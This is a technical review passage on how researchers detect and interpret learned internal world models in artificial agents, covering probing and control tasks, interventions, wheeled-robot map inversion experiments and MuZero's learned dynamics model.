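# Transparency of learned internal models in artificial agents: whether a model exists, what it represents and how it is used

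## What an internal model is, and how one is looked for

An internal model is a structure inside an agent, whether animal, person or machine, that stands for something else and that the agent can use to predict or to choose actions. When the structure stands for the agent's surroundings, researchers in artificial intelligence usually call it a world model. An engineer who writes such a model into a machine by hand knows where it is and what each part means. A machine that learns may form a model while being trained for some other purpose. Nobody designed that model, so an observer has to find out whether it exists, what it represents and how the machine uses it. "Transparent" here means visible to an observer, whereas the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls a self-model transparent when its owner cannot see that it is a model.

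### Craik's small-scale model

The modern form of the idea comes from the psychologist Craik (1943), who suggested in *The Nature of Explanation* that an organism may carry in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions. It could then try out several actions on the model, choose the best, and respond to situations before they arise. Craik's running example is bridge design. The engineer describes the bridge in numbers, derives other numbers from them, and translates the result into a prediction that the bridge will carry a train. The prediction matches what building the bridge would have shown, at much lower cost, even though there is no physical bridge in the engineer's head.

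Craik thought machines could do this too. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, adds up oscillations of different frequencies to trace the height of the tide at a given place. It looks nothing like the sea, but it counts as a model because it has what Craik called a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, meaning that it works the same way in the respects that matter for the job. Craik added that any model must break down somewhere because it differs from its original. So a model inside a machine need not look like what it represents, and a structure that fails in some respects may still be a model.

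*The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, a philosophical work, takes from Craik's 1943 book the ideas that models share structure with their targets and that their core function is prediction. Models in learned machines can have one of these properties without the other.

### Keeping track and looking ahead

Suppose a robot moves one square at a time in a grid world, a floor made of squares. A wall with a door in it divides the floor, and the robot has to get from one side to a charger on the other. The route through the door takes six steps, and the route around the end of the wall takes twenty. The door may be open or shut, and a light beside it comes on when it is open. The robot sees only the squares next to it, so it can't see the door for most of the journey.

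If activity inside the robot differs depending on whether the door is open or shut, the robot has a state representation of the door, meaning internal activity that encodes how things are now. A predictive model also encodes how things change, so it can forecast what follows an action. Here it would encode that a push opens a shut door, that an open door swings shut after ten steps, and that a robot that walks into a shut door stays where it was. With only a state representation, the robot can respond to a door it passed some time ago, but it cannot work out what would happen if it pushed the door. Planning requires a predictive model because it means choosing an action by comparing what would follow from several. Nearly everything Craik wanted the small-scale model for requires one too.

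Papers define "world model" differently, so two teams can both report one and have found different things. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires a world model to predict the next state, given a state and an action. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) requires representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which states change. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) requires only a representation of the current state and leaves the effects of actions to later work. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the term surprisingly ambiguous and adopts a definition broad enough to cover all of these.

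Showing that a network represents the current state of its environment takes different evidence from showing that it can predict how that state will change. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) reports both kinds of test on a network that predicts how a game develops. The first reads the player's height, speed and angle from the network's internal activity, to check for a state representation. The second cuts the network off from the game, so that it has to run on its own forecasts, and measures how far those drift from the truth. Only the second tests prediction over time. In this network, an extra training term that made the player's state easier to read also reduced the drift, but a good result on one test doesn't remove the need to run the other.

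### Three questions about a door

The question of existence is whether anything inside the robot tracks the door. The question of content is whether it tracks the door itself or only the light beside it. The question of use is whether the robot uses it to choose a route. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

The question of what a model represents is easy to overlook. As long as the light works, the light and the door always agree, so any activity that tracks one also tracks the other. The difference shows when the bulb burns out. Craik had a version of this worry, that a neural pattern is liable to mislead if it represents two distinct types of thing. A model can also go unused. The robot may register the door correctly but still take the long way round every time, because its training never gave it a reason to do otherwise.

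### What there is to look at

Most of these agents run on neural networks, which are long sequences of arithmetic operations. The input is a list of numbers, in the robot's case a code for the contents of the neighbouring squares. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. Some networks carry part of their activations over from one moment to the next, which gives them a memory that can hold information about, for example, a door that is out of sight.

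The network as a whole computes a policy, a rule that turns the agent's observations, and its goal if it has one, into an action. Zhu writes this as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the history h of observations and past actions and the task g. In training by reward, the designer decides only what earns points. The robot might get one point for reaching the charger and lose a hundredth of a point for each step. Its network starts with random weights, so it moves aimlessly at first. A learning algorithm then adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more points more likely. The reward includes no points for keeping track of the door, so if the robot learns to do this, it is because it saves steps.

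A robot like this one is a model-free agent, meaning it learns to act well without being given a predictive model or built around one. A model-based agent has a built-in component that learns to predict and that the agent consults when it acts. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), developers of both kinds need to design only the training process, and they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

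### Drawing a stored model

The simplest method is to print out the model. If the robot's designers gave it a table with one entry per square, an observer can draw the table as a floor plan and check whether the wall has a gap where the door is. Owen Holland and Rod Goodman did something similar with small wheeled robots in the early 2000s. This works because the designers decided where the model is stored, as Li and colleagues remark of model-based agents in general, so the observer doesn't have to search for it.

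A drawing can show that a model exists, and much of what it represents, if the observer compares it with the real floor at many different moments. It is weak evidence of use, since a robot may store an accurate floor plan without using it to choose a route. The larger limit is that most trained networks contain nothing to draw. Their activations are hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers, and the tide predictor shows that a working model need not look like what it models.

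### Probes

When nothing can be drawn, researchers train a probe, a small predictor that estimates a chosen fact from the activations. For the robot, they would record its activations at thousands of moments, label each moment "open" or "shut", fit the probe to some of the recordings and test it on the rest. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network and can detect patterns that no weighted sum captures.

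Li and colleagues turn this practice into a definition. Let W be the world, α the function that turns the world into the agent's observations, and f₁ the part of the network that turns observations into activations. Let M be a simplified description of the world, here just "open" or "shut". The activations contain a model of the door if there are functions φ and g such that

φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

On the left, φ maps the world directly to the description, as a person would by looking at the door. On the right, the world passes through the robot's sensors and activations, and the probe g reads the answer from the activations. The two results must agree. This requirement would be trivial without further conditions, so Li and colleagues require both φ and g to come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance. They also count the model as learned only if no equally simple function can read the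 same answer from the raw input. If the robot carried a camera that always pointed at the door, a probe's success would reveal little about the robot, because the image would already contain the answer.

So a probe tests whether an internal model exists, and it can also test what the model represents if the researcher chooses the examples carefully. A probe fitted only to moments when the light and the door agree cannot tell them apart, so the researcher has to include moments when the bulb is dead or the light is stuck on. The researcher also has to think of the right concept to look for, because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, a probe finds only concepts that someone has already thought to label. Gupta and Pruthi discuss a thought experiment by Douglas Hofstadter in which falling dominoes form a computer that tests whether a number, such as 641, is prime. One could track the position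 of every domino without learning that a certain domino never falls because 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi use the case to argue that a world model falls short of understanding, but it also illustrates a limit of probing, since a researcher who labels only the positions of dominoes will learn only about those positions.

### What a probe's accuracy is worth

The best-known weakness of a probe is that it is itself a learner. Given enough examples and flexibility, it may learn a fact on its own instead of finding it in the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes on the language network ELMo to name each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags. They also trained probes on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary was given a random tag that it kept wherever it appeared. Linguistic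 knowledge does not help with random tags, so a probe can only memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real tags and 71.2 on random ones. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8. The two probes are about equally accurate on real tags, but the nonlinear one could have reached nearly the same score by memorising tags. Hewitt and Liang reduced its score on random tags to 80.6, with almost no loss of accuracy on real ones, by shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably help. Ranking representations by selectivity, the gap between the two scores, can reverse a ranking by accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but those on the second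 were more selective, at 31.4 points against 26.0.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents this method as the baseline for judging a probe, and researchers now fit the control to whatever shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether a piece of a language model's internal activity will lead to a right answer when pasted into another run. Activity from early in the chain of reasoning does so more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among items at the same position and trained control probes on the result. All 50 probes at the layers of main interest beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same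 control can be used for the robot. If doors tend to be open when it stands near the charger, researchers can shuffle the door labels among moments when it stood on the same square. A probe that reads only location will then do no better with the true labels than with the shuffled ones.

Control tasks can mislead as well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that reached 74 per cent on random tags. By that measure it was the least selective of the methods compared, but other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. Control tasks rest on the assumption, which can be wrong, that random labels are unrelated to what the network encodes, so any success in predicting them is due to the probe. A further baseline is therefore useful, such as the one described in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), which trains the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights.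 Probes recover a significant amount of information even from these random networks, so a score on the trained network is meaningful only when compared with the score on the random one.

None of this shows whether a network uses the information a probe finds. Belinkov's review describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained networks on data in which one property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read the property from the activations. By analogy, suppose a robot is trained in a world where the door is always open. If it later encounters a shut door, a probe might be able to tell from its activations that the door is shut, even though the robot's policy need not depend on the difference. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that probes should be used only to generate hypotheses, and that confirming those hypotheses requires other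 methods, especially interventions.

### Interventions and lesions

An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's activations, made to test whether behaviour changes as their supposed meaning predicts. Suppose the door is shut and the robot is starting on the long way round. The researcher changes the activations that seem to encode the door so that they represent it as open. If the robot then heads for the door, while still avoiding walls and going to the same charger, those activations drive its choice of route. In a well-known example, such edits changed the moves produced by Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello.

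One careful version takes the new values from a real run. The researcher runs the robot once with the door open, copies the relevant activations, and pastes them into a run with the door shut. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call this an interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have had on a different input. Each pasted value, at least, is one the network produces by itself. The method can also help show what the activations represent. If activations copied from a run with the light on and the door shut send the robot to the door, they represented the light.

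The activations that represent "door" are seldom all in one place, so researchers have to search for them. One method is distributed alignment search, which *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies to the language model Llama. Researchers first write a small algorithm that the network might be following, such as "if the door is open, go through, otherwise go round". They then train a linear map to find a few directions in the activations along which swapping values changes the network's output just as swapping the variable "door" would change the algorithm's output. The score is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match.

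Lesioning, a term from brain research, is a cruder method in which the researcher sets a group of activations to zero, or to their average, and watches what fails. If the robot still moves competently but now picks its route without regard to the door, the missing part mattered to how the robot uses its model. Lesions reveal little about what a part represents, and they can overstate or understate its importance. The damaged network runs on values it never met in training, so the robot may fail for reasons unrelated to the door. Other parts of the network may also take over, leaving the robot's behaviour unchanged even though it relied on the missing part when intact. Sharkey and colleagues list this backup behaviour among the open problems in tracing how networks work.

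### Tests of behaviour

A researcher can also change the robot's environment without examining its internals. For example, they can shut the door, leave the light on, and see which way the robot goes as it passes. This is often the easiest way to test whether the door or the light determines the route, and it works on systems whose internals can't be inspected.

Behavioural evidence cannot easily establish that an internal model exists. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts every position in a game of noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. Its behaviour is perfect, but it seems unhelpful to credit it with a model of the game. Some theorems, beginning with the good regulator theorem of 1970, derive internal structure from competent behaviour, but Geiger and colleagues observe that such results leave open how the structure shows up inside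 the agent. An observer also sees only a sample of what an agent would do.

### When the mapping does the work

A change in behaviour under intervention is harder to explain away than a correlation found by probing, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that intervention tests can share a weakness of probing. Testing whether a network follows an algorithm requires a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Researchers have mostly kept this mapping linear, though the underlying theory doesn't require it. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, then under mild conditions any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, with perfect scores under intervention. The main conditions are that each layer preserves all the information in the input, that each layer can give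 rise to every output, and that the network is big enough for the algorithm to fit.

If the robot's activations preserve everything it has observed, a sufficiently elaborate mapping can compute from them whether the door is open. It can also compute which activations would make the robot turn left. The mapping can therefore produce a perfect "door variable" even if the robot has never combined its observations to determine whether the door is open.

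The experiments support this. In one, language models were given a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and they had to supply the name Juana. With a flexible nonlinear mapping, the proposed algorithm matched models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, although the smaller ones never learned the task. It also matched them perfectly when their weights were still random. A network that has learned nothing cannot be following the algorithm in any interesting sense, so the mapping must have supplied it. Researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss what a network encodes in some other way, which other research suggests does happen. But if they allow any mapping, a match is not evidence that the network follows the algorithm.

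Geiger and colleagues reply that a network does implement an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some mapping gives this kind of control over it, but they deny that this explains much. They argue that an explanation should predict what the system will do in untried cases, which requires a mapping that follows how the system itself works. They imagine a child who can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two verdicts agree. A child who has grasped the general procedure should have no difficulty when arrows replace the faces. If the child does struggle, the first test did not show a grasp of that procedure. As a similar case in language models, they cite research by Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in an unfamiliar currency.

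Sutter and colleagues' results support this reply. Their flexible mapping failed on sentences with names that had not appeared in its training. Their linear mapping came close to a perfect score only once the 410-million-parameter model had finished training, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's ability. But the test cases must differ from the training cases in a relevant way. The flexible mappings had passed on held-out sentences with familiar names, even in random networks, so the usual practice of setting aside part of the data would not have revealed this failure. For the robot, a fair test would fit the mapping in some rooms and try it in others, with the door in a different wall and the light gone.

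Researchers have not yet settled how tight the restriction should be. Sutter and colleagues advise using a linear mapping when there is reason to think the network encodes the feature linearly, and otherwise explicitly trading off the mapping's accuracy against its complexity. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to depend on the kind of agent and the kind of task.

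## Wheeled robots whose stored model could be drawn as a map

The dispute over mappings matters less when an agent's designers have decided in advance how it will store its model. Owen Holland and Rod Goodman worked with such agents because they wanted to study machine consciousness. In *Robots with internal models* (2003), they described themselves as engineers who "would like to build a conscious machine".

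The talk *(Autonomous robots) +(Dynamic environment) +(Intelligent control) =Consciousness?* outlined a plan to start with a simple robot in a simple environment, then make the environment harder and give the robot more power to build and use models. Throughout, the researchers would keep looking inside the robot, which they called "spying on the robot's internal models and processes". They hoped to see functions and malfunctions characteristic of consciousness, and expected the key step to come when the robot's model split into a model of the world and a model of the robot itself. Inspecting the robot's models in this way is useful even to people who do not share that hope.

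In a later talk, *Computation, cognition, and control*, Holland took the term "internal model" from Craik and used it to mean a predictive model rather than a static picture. The models in the first experiments were more modest.

### Grouping readings into concepts

The robot was a simulated Khepera, a round machine about 55 millimetres across with two separately driven wheels and eight infrared sensors, which detect objects up to roughly its own width away. Holland and Goodman built its model with the adaptive resource-allocating vector quantizer (ARAVQ), a method Fredrik Linåker and Lars Niklasson had published in 2000. The method exploits the fact that a robot's readings often stay much the same for a while. While a robot follows a straight wall, for example, its distance from the wall and the speed of its wheels stay the same.

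At each time step the method takes ten numbers, eight distance readings and two wheel speeds, and scales them to lie between 0 and 1. It averages the last n of these readings to smooth out noise. If the average describes a situation that is both steady and new, the method adds it to a list of "concepts". Linåker and Niklasson, in *Sensory Flow Segmentation using a Resource Allocating Vector Quantizer*, which presents an earlier version, put the two conditions into one inequality:

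d(x̄) ≤ min(ε, d(M) − δ).

Here d(x̄) is the mean distance between the last n readings and their average x̄, and d(M) is the mean distance between the same readings and the nearest concepts on the list M. The limit ε ensures that the readings are steady, so that a burst of noise doesn't become a concept. The margin δ ensures that the new concept fits the readings clearly better than the existing ones do, so that the list doesn't fill with near-duplicates. Linåker and Niklasson set n to 10, ε to 0.2 and δ to 0.9.

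From then on, the method labels each time step with the concept nearest to the current average. The later ARAVQ also nudges a concept towards readings that match it closely. *Unsupervised On-line Data Reduction for Memorisation and Learning in Mobile Robotics* (Linåker, 2003) demonstrates this on a single noisy signal that averages 0.3 for fifty steps and 0.7 afterwards. The method forms its first concept at step 5 and its second at about step 55, with a value of 0.678. By step 100, the nudging has brought that value to 0.697.

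The method forms concepts without anyone specifying them in advance. In an environment of two rooms joined by a corridor, it formed three, which Linåker and Niklasson named "wall", "corner" and "corridor" after seeing where the robot used them. When they added a corridor with a bend, the method formed a fourth concept the first time the robot encountered it.

The robot's experience is then reduced to a list of concepts, each with the number of steps it lasted. Linåker and Niklasson turned this list back into a picture with a procedure they called inversion. For each concept, they looked up the distance at which a surface would produce the stored sensor readings, and drew a surface there. They then moved a simulated robot at the stored wheel speeds for the recorded number of steps, drawing the surfaces again at every step.

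### One lap of a room

Suppose a robot drives round an L-shaped room, keeping the wall on its right. A box stands close to one of the two long walls, so for part of the way the robot has something on both sides. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume it moves one centimetre per step on the straight and takes five steps to make each right-angled turn on the spot. The robot forms four concepts.

| Concept | Stored sensor readings | Stored wheel speeds |
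|---|---|---|
| Wall | Strong on the right | Both forward |
| Corridor | Strong on both sides | Both forward |
| Left turn | Strong ahead and on the right | Left back, right forward |
| Right turn | Faint on the right | Left forward, right back |

One lap gives this record:

wall 20, corridor 20, wall 20, left turn 5, wall 30, left turn 5, wall 30, right turn 5, wall 30, left turn 5, wall 30, left turn 5, wall 60, left turn 5.

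The lap takes 270 steps, so the robot would have to store 2,700 numbers to keep every reading. The record consists of only 14 labels and 14 counts, plus 40 numbers for the four concepts.

To draw the map, the observer places a robot on a blank sheet, facing right. The first entry produces a 20-centimetre line on the robot's right. The second extends that line and adds a parallel one on the robot's left, which is the near side of the box. After the third entry, the robot has travelled 60 centimetres and turned left, so it faces up the page. After the last entry, it is back where it began, facing right again, and the lines form a closed L-shaped outline.

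This closure is a useful check because it requires no knowledge of the real room. If the robot had missed a corner, the outline would not close. But the drawing includes only one side of the box and nothing from the middle of the room, and it does not distinguish a box from a wall at the same distance.

### How good the maps were

In one of Linåker's environments, a lap of 702 steps was reduced to 16 entries. In a more complicated one, 1,866 steps were reduced to 45 entries using five concepts. The maps drawn from these entries both reproduced the shape of the route, and each drawn route ended roughly where it began, although the robot's sensors gave no information about position.

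On the first lap of the simpler environment, the readings at the first corner were not steady enough to form a concept, so the robot treated them as noise and the drawn map was badly distorted. The distortion showed that the robot's record lacked a corner. The second lap produced a good map, after the method had formed a concept for corners.

A more basic weakness is that the method defines each concept by a single set of readings, and no single set fits a corridor that gradually widens. The choice of thresholds also matters. In one room, thresholds that produced six or more concepts could give the same spot different labels on different laps.

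### Putting the stored model in charge

A fixed wall-following program drove the robot while it recorded these laps, so deleting the stored model would not have changed the robot's path.

*Progress in machine consciousness* (Gamez, 2008), a review of the field, describes how Holland and Goodman programmed a simulated Khepera robot to follow walls and avoid obstacles. They let the ARAVQ form concepts, then inverted these into a picture of the robot's internal model. They found that the model could also control the robot accurately, process new or incomplete data, detect anomalies and inform decisions.

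The storage format suggests how this is possible. Each concept stores sensor readings with wheel speeds, so a controller can find the concept closest to the current readings and send its wheel speeds to the motors. If one sensor fails, the other seven may still identify the right concept, which also holds a plausible value for the missing reading. "Inform decisions" is the vaguest of the four results. Gamez does not describe the robot planning, and a record of one lap along the walls contains nothing about what would happen if the robot cut across the middle.

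Linåker's thesis describes anomaly detection in more detail. The robot stored one lap as a reference, then patrolled and compared each new entry with the stored one, allowing the counts to vary by a fixed percentage. It stopped and sounded an alarm when Linåker closed a doorway, moved one, opened another or widened one. It reacted late to the widened doorway because the corridor before it was so long that the permitted variation covered the doorway's early start. The robot detected only that the doorway went on too long. It detected the change sooner when Linåker opened another doorway nearby, which gave it a closer reference point.

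### A robot that drove without its sensors

A second group, in Sweden, tested whether a robot could steer by its own predictions. Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow (2005), in *Internal simulation of perception*, started from the neuroscientist Germund Hesslow's hypothesis that we think ahead by simulating action and perception. In this account, the brain prepares a movement without making it, predicts what the senses would register, and responds to that prediction as if it were real.

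In their first attempt, they rewarded a simulated Khepera for following corridors and for predicting its next sensor readings accurately. When they replaced the real readings with the predicted ones for ten steps at a time, the robot began turns too late or turned the wrong way. The front sensors had such a short range that they were rarely active, so predicting "no change" was nearly always right but failed just when a turn was due.

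For the next attempt, Ziemke and colleagues gave the robot a sensor with a range of about 30 centimetres and a simpler world, a square circuit of four equal corridors with a rod beyond the end of each. The robot could see the rods but not the walls. One small network turned the sensor's ten values into wheel speeds. A second network used the sensor values and wheel speeds to predict the ten sensor values for the next step. To "blindfold" the robot, the researchers repeatedly fed these predictions into the first network in place of the real readings.

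They trained the networks by artificial evolution, keeping and varying the connection weights that scored best. The score at each step was

f = v_l + v_r − |v_l − v_r|,

where v_l and v_r are the speeds of the left and right wheels. It rewards fast, straight driving. The first network evolved with real sensor input. The second then evolved under the same score, with the robot blindfolded, so it earned nothing for accurate predictions as such. It only had to produce inputs that made the robot drive well.

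In the best-documented run, the robot drove one lap with its sensors on and a second with no sensory input. The blind lap lasted more than 100 steps and included four well-timed turns, and the two paths are hard to tell apart when drawn together. Many other blind runs eventually ended in a collision. In one, the robot made its first turn too early and at the wrong angle, but when the researchers removed the walls and let it continue, it traced the shape of the circuit quite accurately.

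However, Ziemke and colleagues found no prediction network whose output resembled the real sensor values. The first network also worked differently in the two laps. With real input, one of its internal units, h2, controlled the turns. As the robot rounded the end of a corridor, it lost sight of the rod, h2 became less active, the right wheel slowed, and the robot turned right for five steps. During the blind lap, h2 stayed fully active. Two other units, h1 and h3, slowed the right wheel instead, and the turn took four steps.

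The difference arises because a robot that can see the rods only has to react to them, while a blind robot has to time its turns. Neither network had any memory of its own, so the blind robot used the made-up sensor values more as a clock than as a view of the rods. Several of them changed gradually from step to step, which let the robot keep track of how far through the lap it was.

Without sensory input, the robot couldn't have been reacting to its surroundings, so its behaviour was good evidence that some internal model existed, but poor evidence of what the model represented. The predicted sensor values didn't match the real ones, although anyone watching the two laps might reasonably conclude that the robot was picturing the rods it could no longer see. Ziemke and colleagues themselves doubted whether to call the result a simulation of perception, though they found some resemblance between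 the real and blind laps in the activity of h1 and h3. They could see the mismatch at the input only because they had a real sensor reading to compare with each predicted number.

The experiment also shows that a network's accuracy and its ability to steer the robot need separate tests. The prediction network steered the robot successfully, but the researchers would have rejected it if they had judged it by its accuracy. The earlier network was trained for accuracy but could not steer.

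### Drawing a run that never happened

Jon Stening, Henrik Jacobsson and Tom Ziemke combined the two approaches in a 2005 paper in AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness*. Their robot followed the walls of two rooms of different sizes, joined by a short corridor. The ARAVQ reduced the robot's experience to three concepts: following a wall, turning left and driving along the corridor. A second network learned to predict which concept would come next and how long the current one would last. After ten changes of concept the robot stopped, and the network continued the lap using its own predictions. Stening and colleagues then inverted these predictions to draw a journey the robot had not made.

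The simulated run had every concept in the right order, but its durations were much less accurate. Turns lasted about 0.6 seconds, as they should, but two stretches of wall that really took 2.9 and 6.5 seconds each lasted 1.2 seconds in the simulation. A full lap has sixteen concepts, eight for each room, and the order is the same in both rooms. In the published numbers, the simulated durations repeat almost exactly after every eight concepts, as they would if the robot kept going round one room. The perfect score for order therefore does not show that the robot had represented two rooms.

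Another test in the same paper supports the same conclusion. The moving robot still predicted more than 99 per cent of concepts correctly when the researchers made the small room longer, but nearly all its predictions failed when they closed the corridor. The network had learned the order of features along the route but not much about their size.

The drawing did not look like the rooms. With only three concepts, most of each right turn beside the corridor counted as "following a wall", so the drawn path bent in the wrong places and did not return to its start. A drawing based on the concepts the robot had recorded while moving had the same fault. With five concepts, the recorded lap produced a much more recognisable map, but the network predicted at most 18 of the 20 changes in that longer sequence correctly, missing the two concepts that occurred only once per lap.

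Stening and colleagues argued that the drawing of how the robot categorised its world while moving should be compared with the drawing of how it "imagined" that world while standing still, rather than with the real rooms. The two drawings were fairly similar. Both comparisons matter for working out what the model represents. The distortions in the first drawing show what the three concepts lost, and the differences between the two drawings show what the prediction network then got wrong. The robot did not use the model, and Stening and colleagues called their abstraction and prediction mechanisms "mere observers of the robot's behavior".

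### What made these models easy to inspect

These researchers had built the structures they were inspecting, so they already knew whether anything connected the model to the wheels, and therefore much about whether and how the robot used it. *Robots with Internal Models* (Winfield, 2014) extends this kind of design to robots that carry a simulator of themselves and their surroundings, in which they can test actions before taking them.

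The researchers still had to check what a model represented, but this took little work. There were only a few concepts, each a set of ten numbers with known physical meanings, and the researchers could compare the drawing with a plan of the room. Even the clock-like signals in the blindfolded robot passed through only ten inputs and a handful of internal units, which could be examined one by one.

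A small difference in storage format made inspection harder. An earlier system by Stefano Nolfi and Jun Tani, built for the same kind of robot, also found walls, corners and corridors, but it formed its categories from the internal activations of a prediction network instead of from the sensor and motor values themselves. Linåker pointed out that inversion could not be applied to it directly, because its categories were not stored as distances and wheel speeds, and further learning could change what a given pattern of activations stood for.

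## MuZero and other agents built around a learned model

The designers of the wheeled robots decided where a robot would store its model and in what form, but the designers of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, decided only where. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how they built MuZero around a network that predicts what follows an action. An observer can therefore tell from the design that MuZero has a predictive component and which activations to look at, but not what those activations represent or how much MuZero's play depends on them.

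### How MuZero chooses a move

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, looked ahead in chess, shogi and Go with a simulator that contained the rules. MuZero replaces the simulator with three functions that it learns together:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The first, h, turns the observations so far, such as recent board positions or video frames, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The third, f, takes a hidden state and gives a value v, which estimates the total reward still to come, and a preference p for each possible action. The program can apply g repeatedly to simulate a sequence of actions without taking them in the real game.

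A tree search decides which imagined games to follow. Each simulation starts from the present hidden state. At every position it has already explored, it takes the move with the highest score on

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average result of move a so far, P(a) is the preference that f gave it, and c is about 1.25. N is the number of times the search has tried any move from this position, and N(a) is the number of times it has tried a. When the search reaches an untried move, it runs g and f once, adds the new hidden state to the tree and updates the averages along the path. After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari games, MuZero picks a move, favouring those the search tried most often.

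The second term keeps the search close to the preferences. Suppose that in 16 tries from one position, the search has tried one move (preference 0.9) 15 times and another (preference 0.1) once. The first move still gets a bonus of 0.28, while the second gets 0.25. The search will neglect the second move unless its results are clearly better.

MuZero used this method to match AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceed it in Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

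### Why the hidden state need not picture the board

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the three functions on stretches of real play, running g for five steps with the moves actually made. At each step, they trained the predicted reward to match the reward received, the value to match later results, and the preferences to match the moves the search had concentrated on. Training never compared the hidden state with the board. They write that the hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it".

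This kind of training aims at value equivalence, which Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined through the Bellman update:

(T_π v)(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ].

Here π is a policy, v is any function that assigns a value to each state, r is the reward, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The update estimates the value of state s from one step of reward and the value of the next state. A model is value equivalent to the environment for a given set of policies and set of functions v if its rewards and transitions produce the same updates as the environment's for every policy and function in those sets. Such a model can ignore aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task, as *Proper Value Equivalence*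 (2021) points out, whereas conventional models may devote capacity to them.

A model can be value equivalent for the policy an agent follows but misleading about other policies. For example, the robot in the grid world might be on either of two floors, one with an open door in the wall and the other with a plain gap in the same place. It needs six steps to reach the charger on either floor, so with one point for arriving and a hundredth off for each step, both are worth 0.94. A hidden state that doesn't distinguish the door from the gap gives the right rewards, values and moves for a robot that goes straight through. But the door swings shut after ten steps. If the robot waits that long before setting off, the rewards on the two floors differ, and the model must be wrong about at least one of them.

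### Actions the agent would not take

MuZero learns from games it has played, so its model gets little training on moves it seldom makes. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured the consequences. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft, and 20 to play Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. For a sequence of h actions, they defined the model's error as

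| Σ γᵏ rₖ − Σ γᵏ uₖ |,

where both sums run from k = 0 to h − 1, rₖ is the true reward at step k and uₖ is the reward the model predicts.

When the actions came from the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero over short sequences and grew with length, even within the five or ten steps for which He and colleagues had trained the models. They then tried every sequence of eight actions in the pole task and of four actions in the other two. In all three tasks, the error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Models saved early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents reached later. This was much less evident in Breakout, where the sequences may have been too short to reveal it.

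These errors matter for planning. He and colleagues replaced the values from f with random play inside the learned model, so that the search had to rely on g. When they also gave every move an equal preference, the search failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. In the pole task it worked to some degree, but much worse than the same search with the true dynamics. Restoring the agent's own preferences made planning useful again in the pole and landing tasks, although the gain over following the preferences alone was small compared with the gain from planning with the true dynamics. In Breakout, planning with the learned model never did better than following the preferences alone. He and colleagues concluded that the preferences save time and also keep the search among moves for which the model is fairly accurate.

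An observer who watches the model only while the agent plays normally will therefore overestimate how accurate it is. The model may make poor predictions about actions the agent would never take, and someone checking the agent's safety or understanding would often want to ask about those actions.

### Turning hidden states back into pictures

Rewards show only indirectly what a hidden state represents. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) looked more directly by training MuZero agents with a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a board or a screen. The agents were trained on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (a game of getting five stones in a row), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong.

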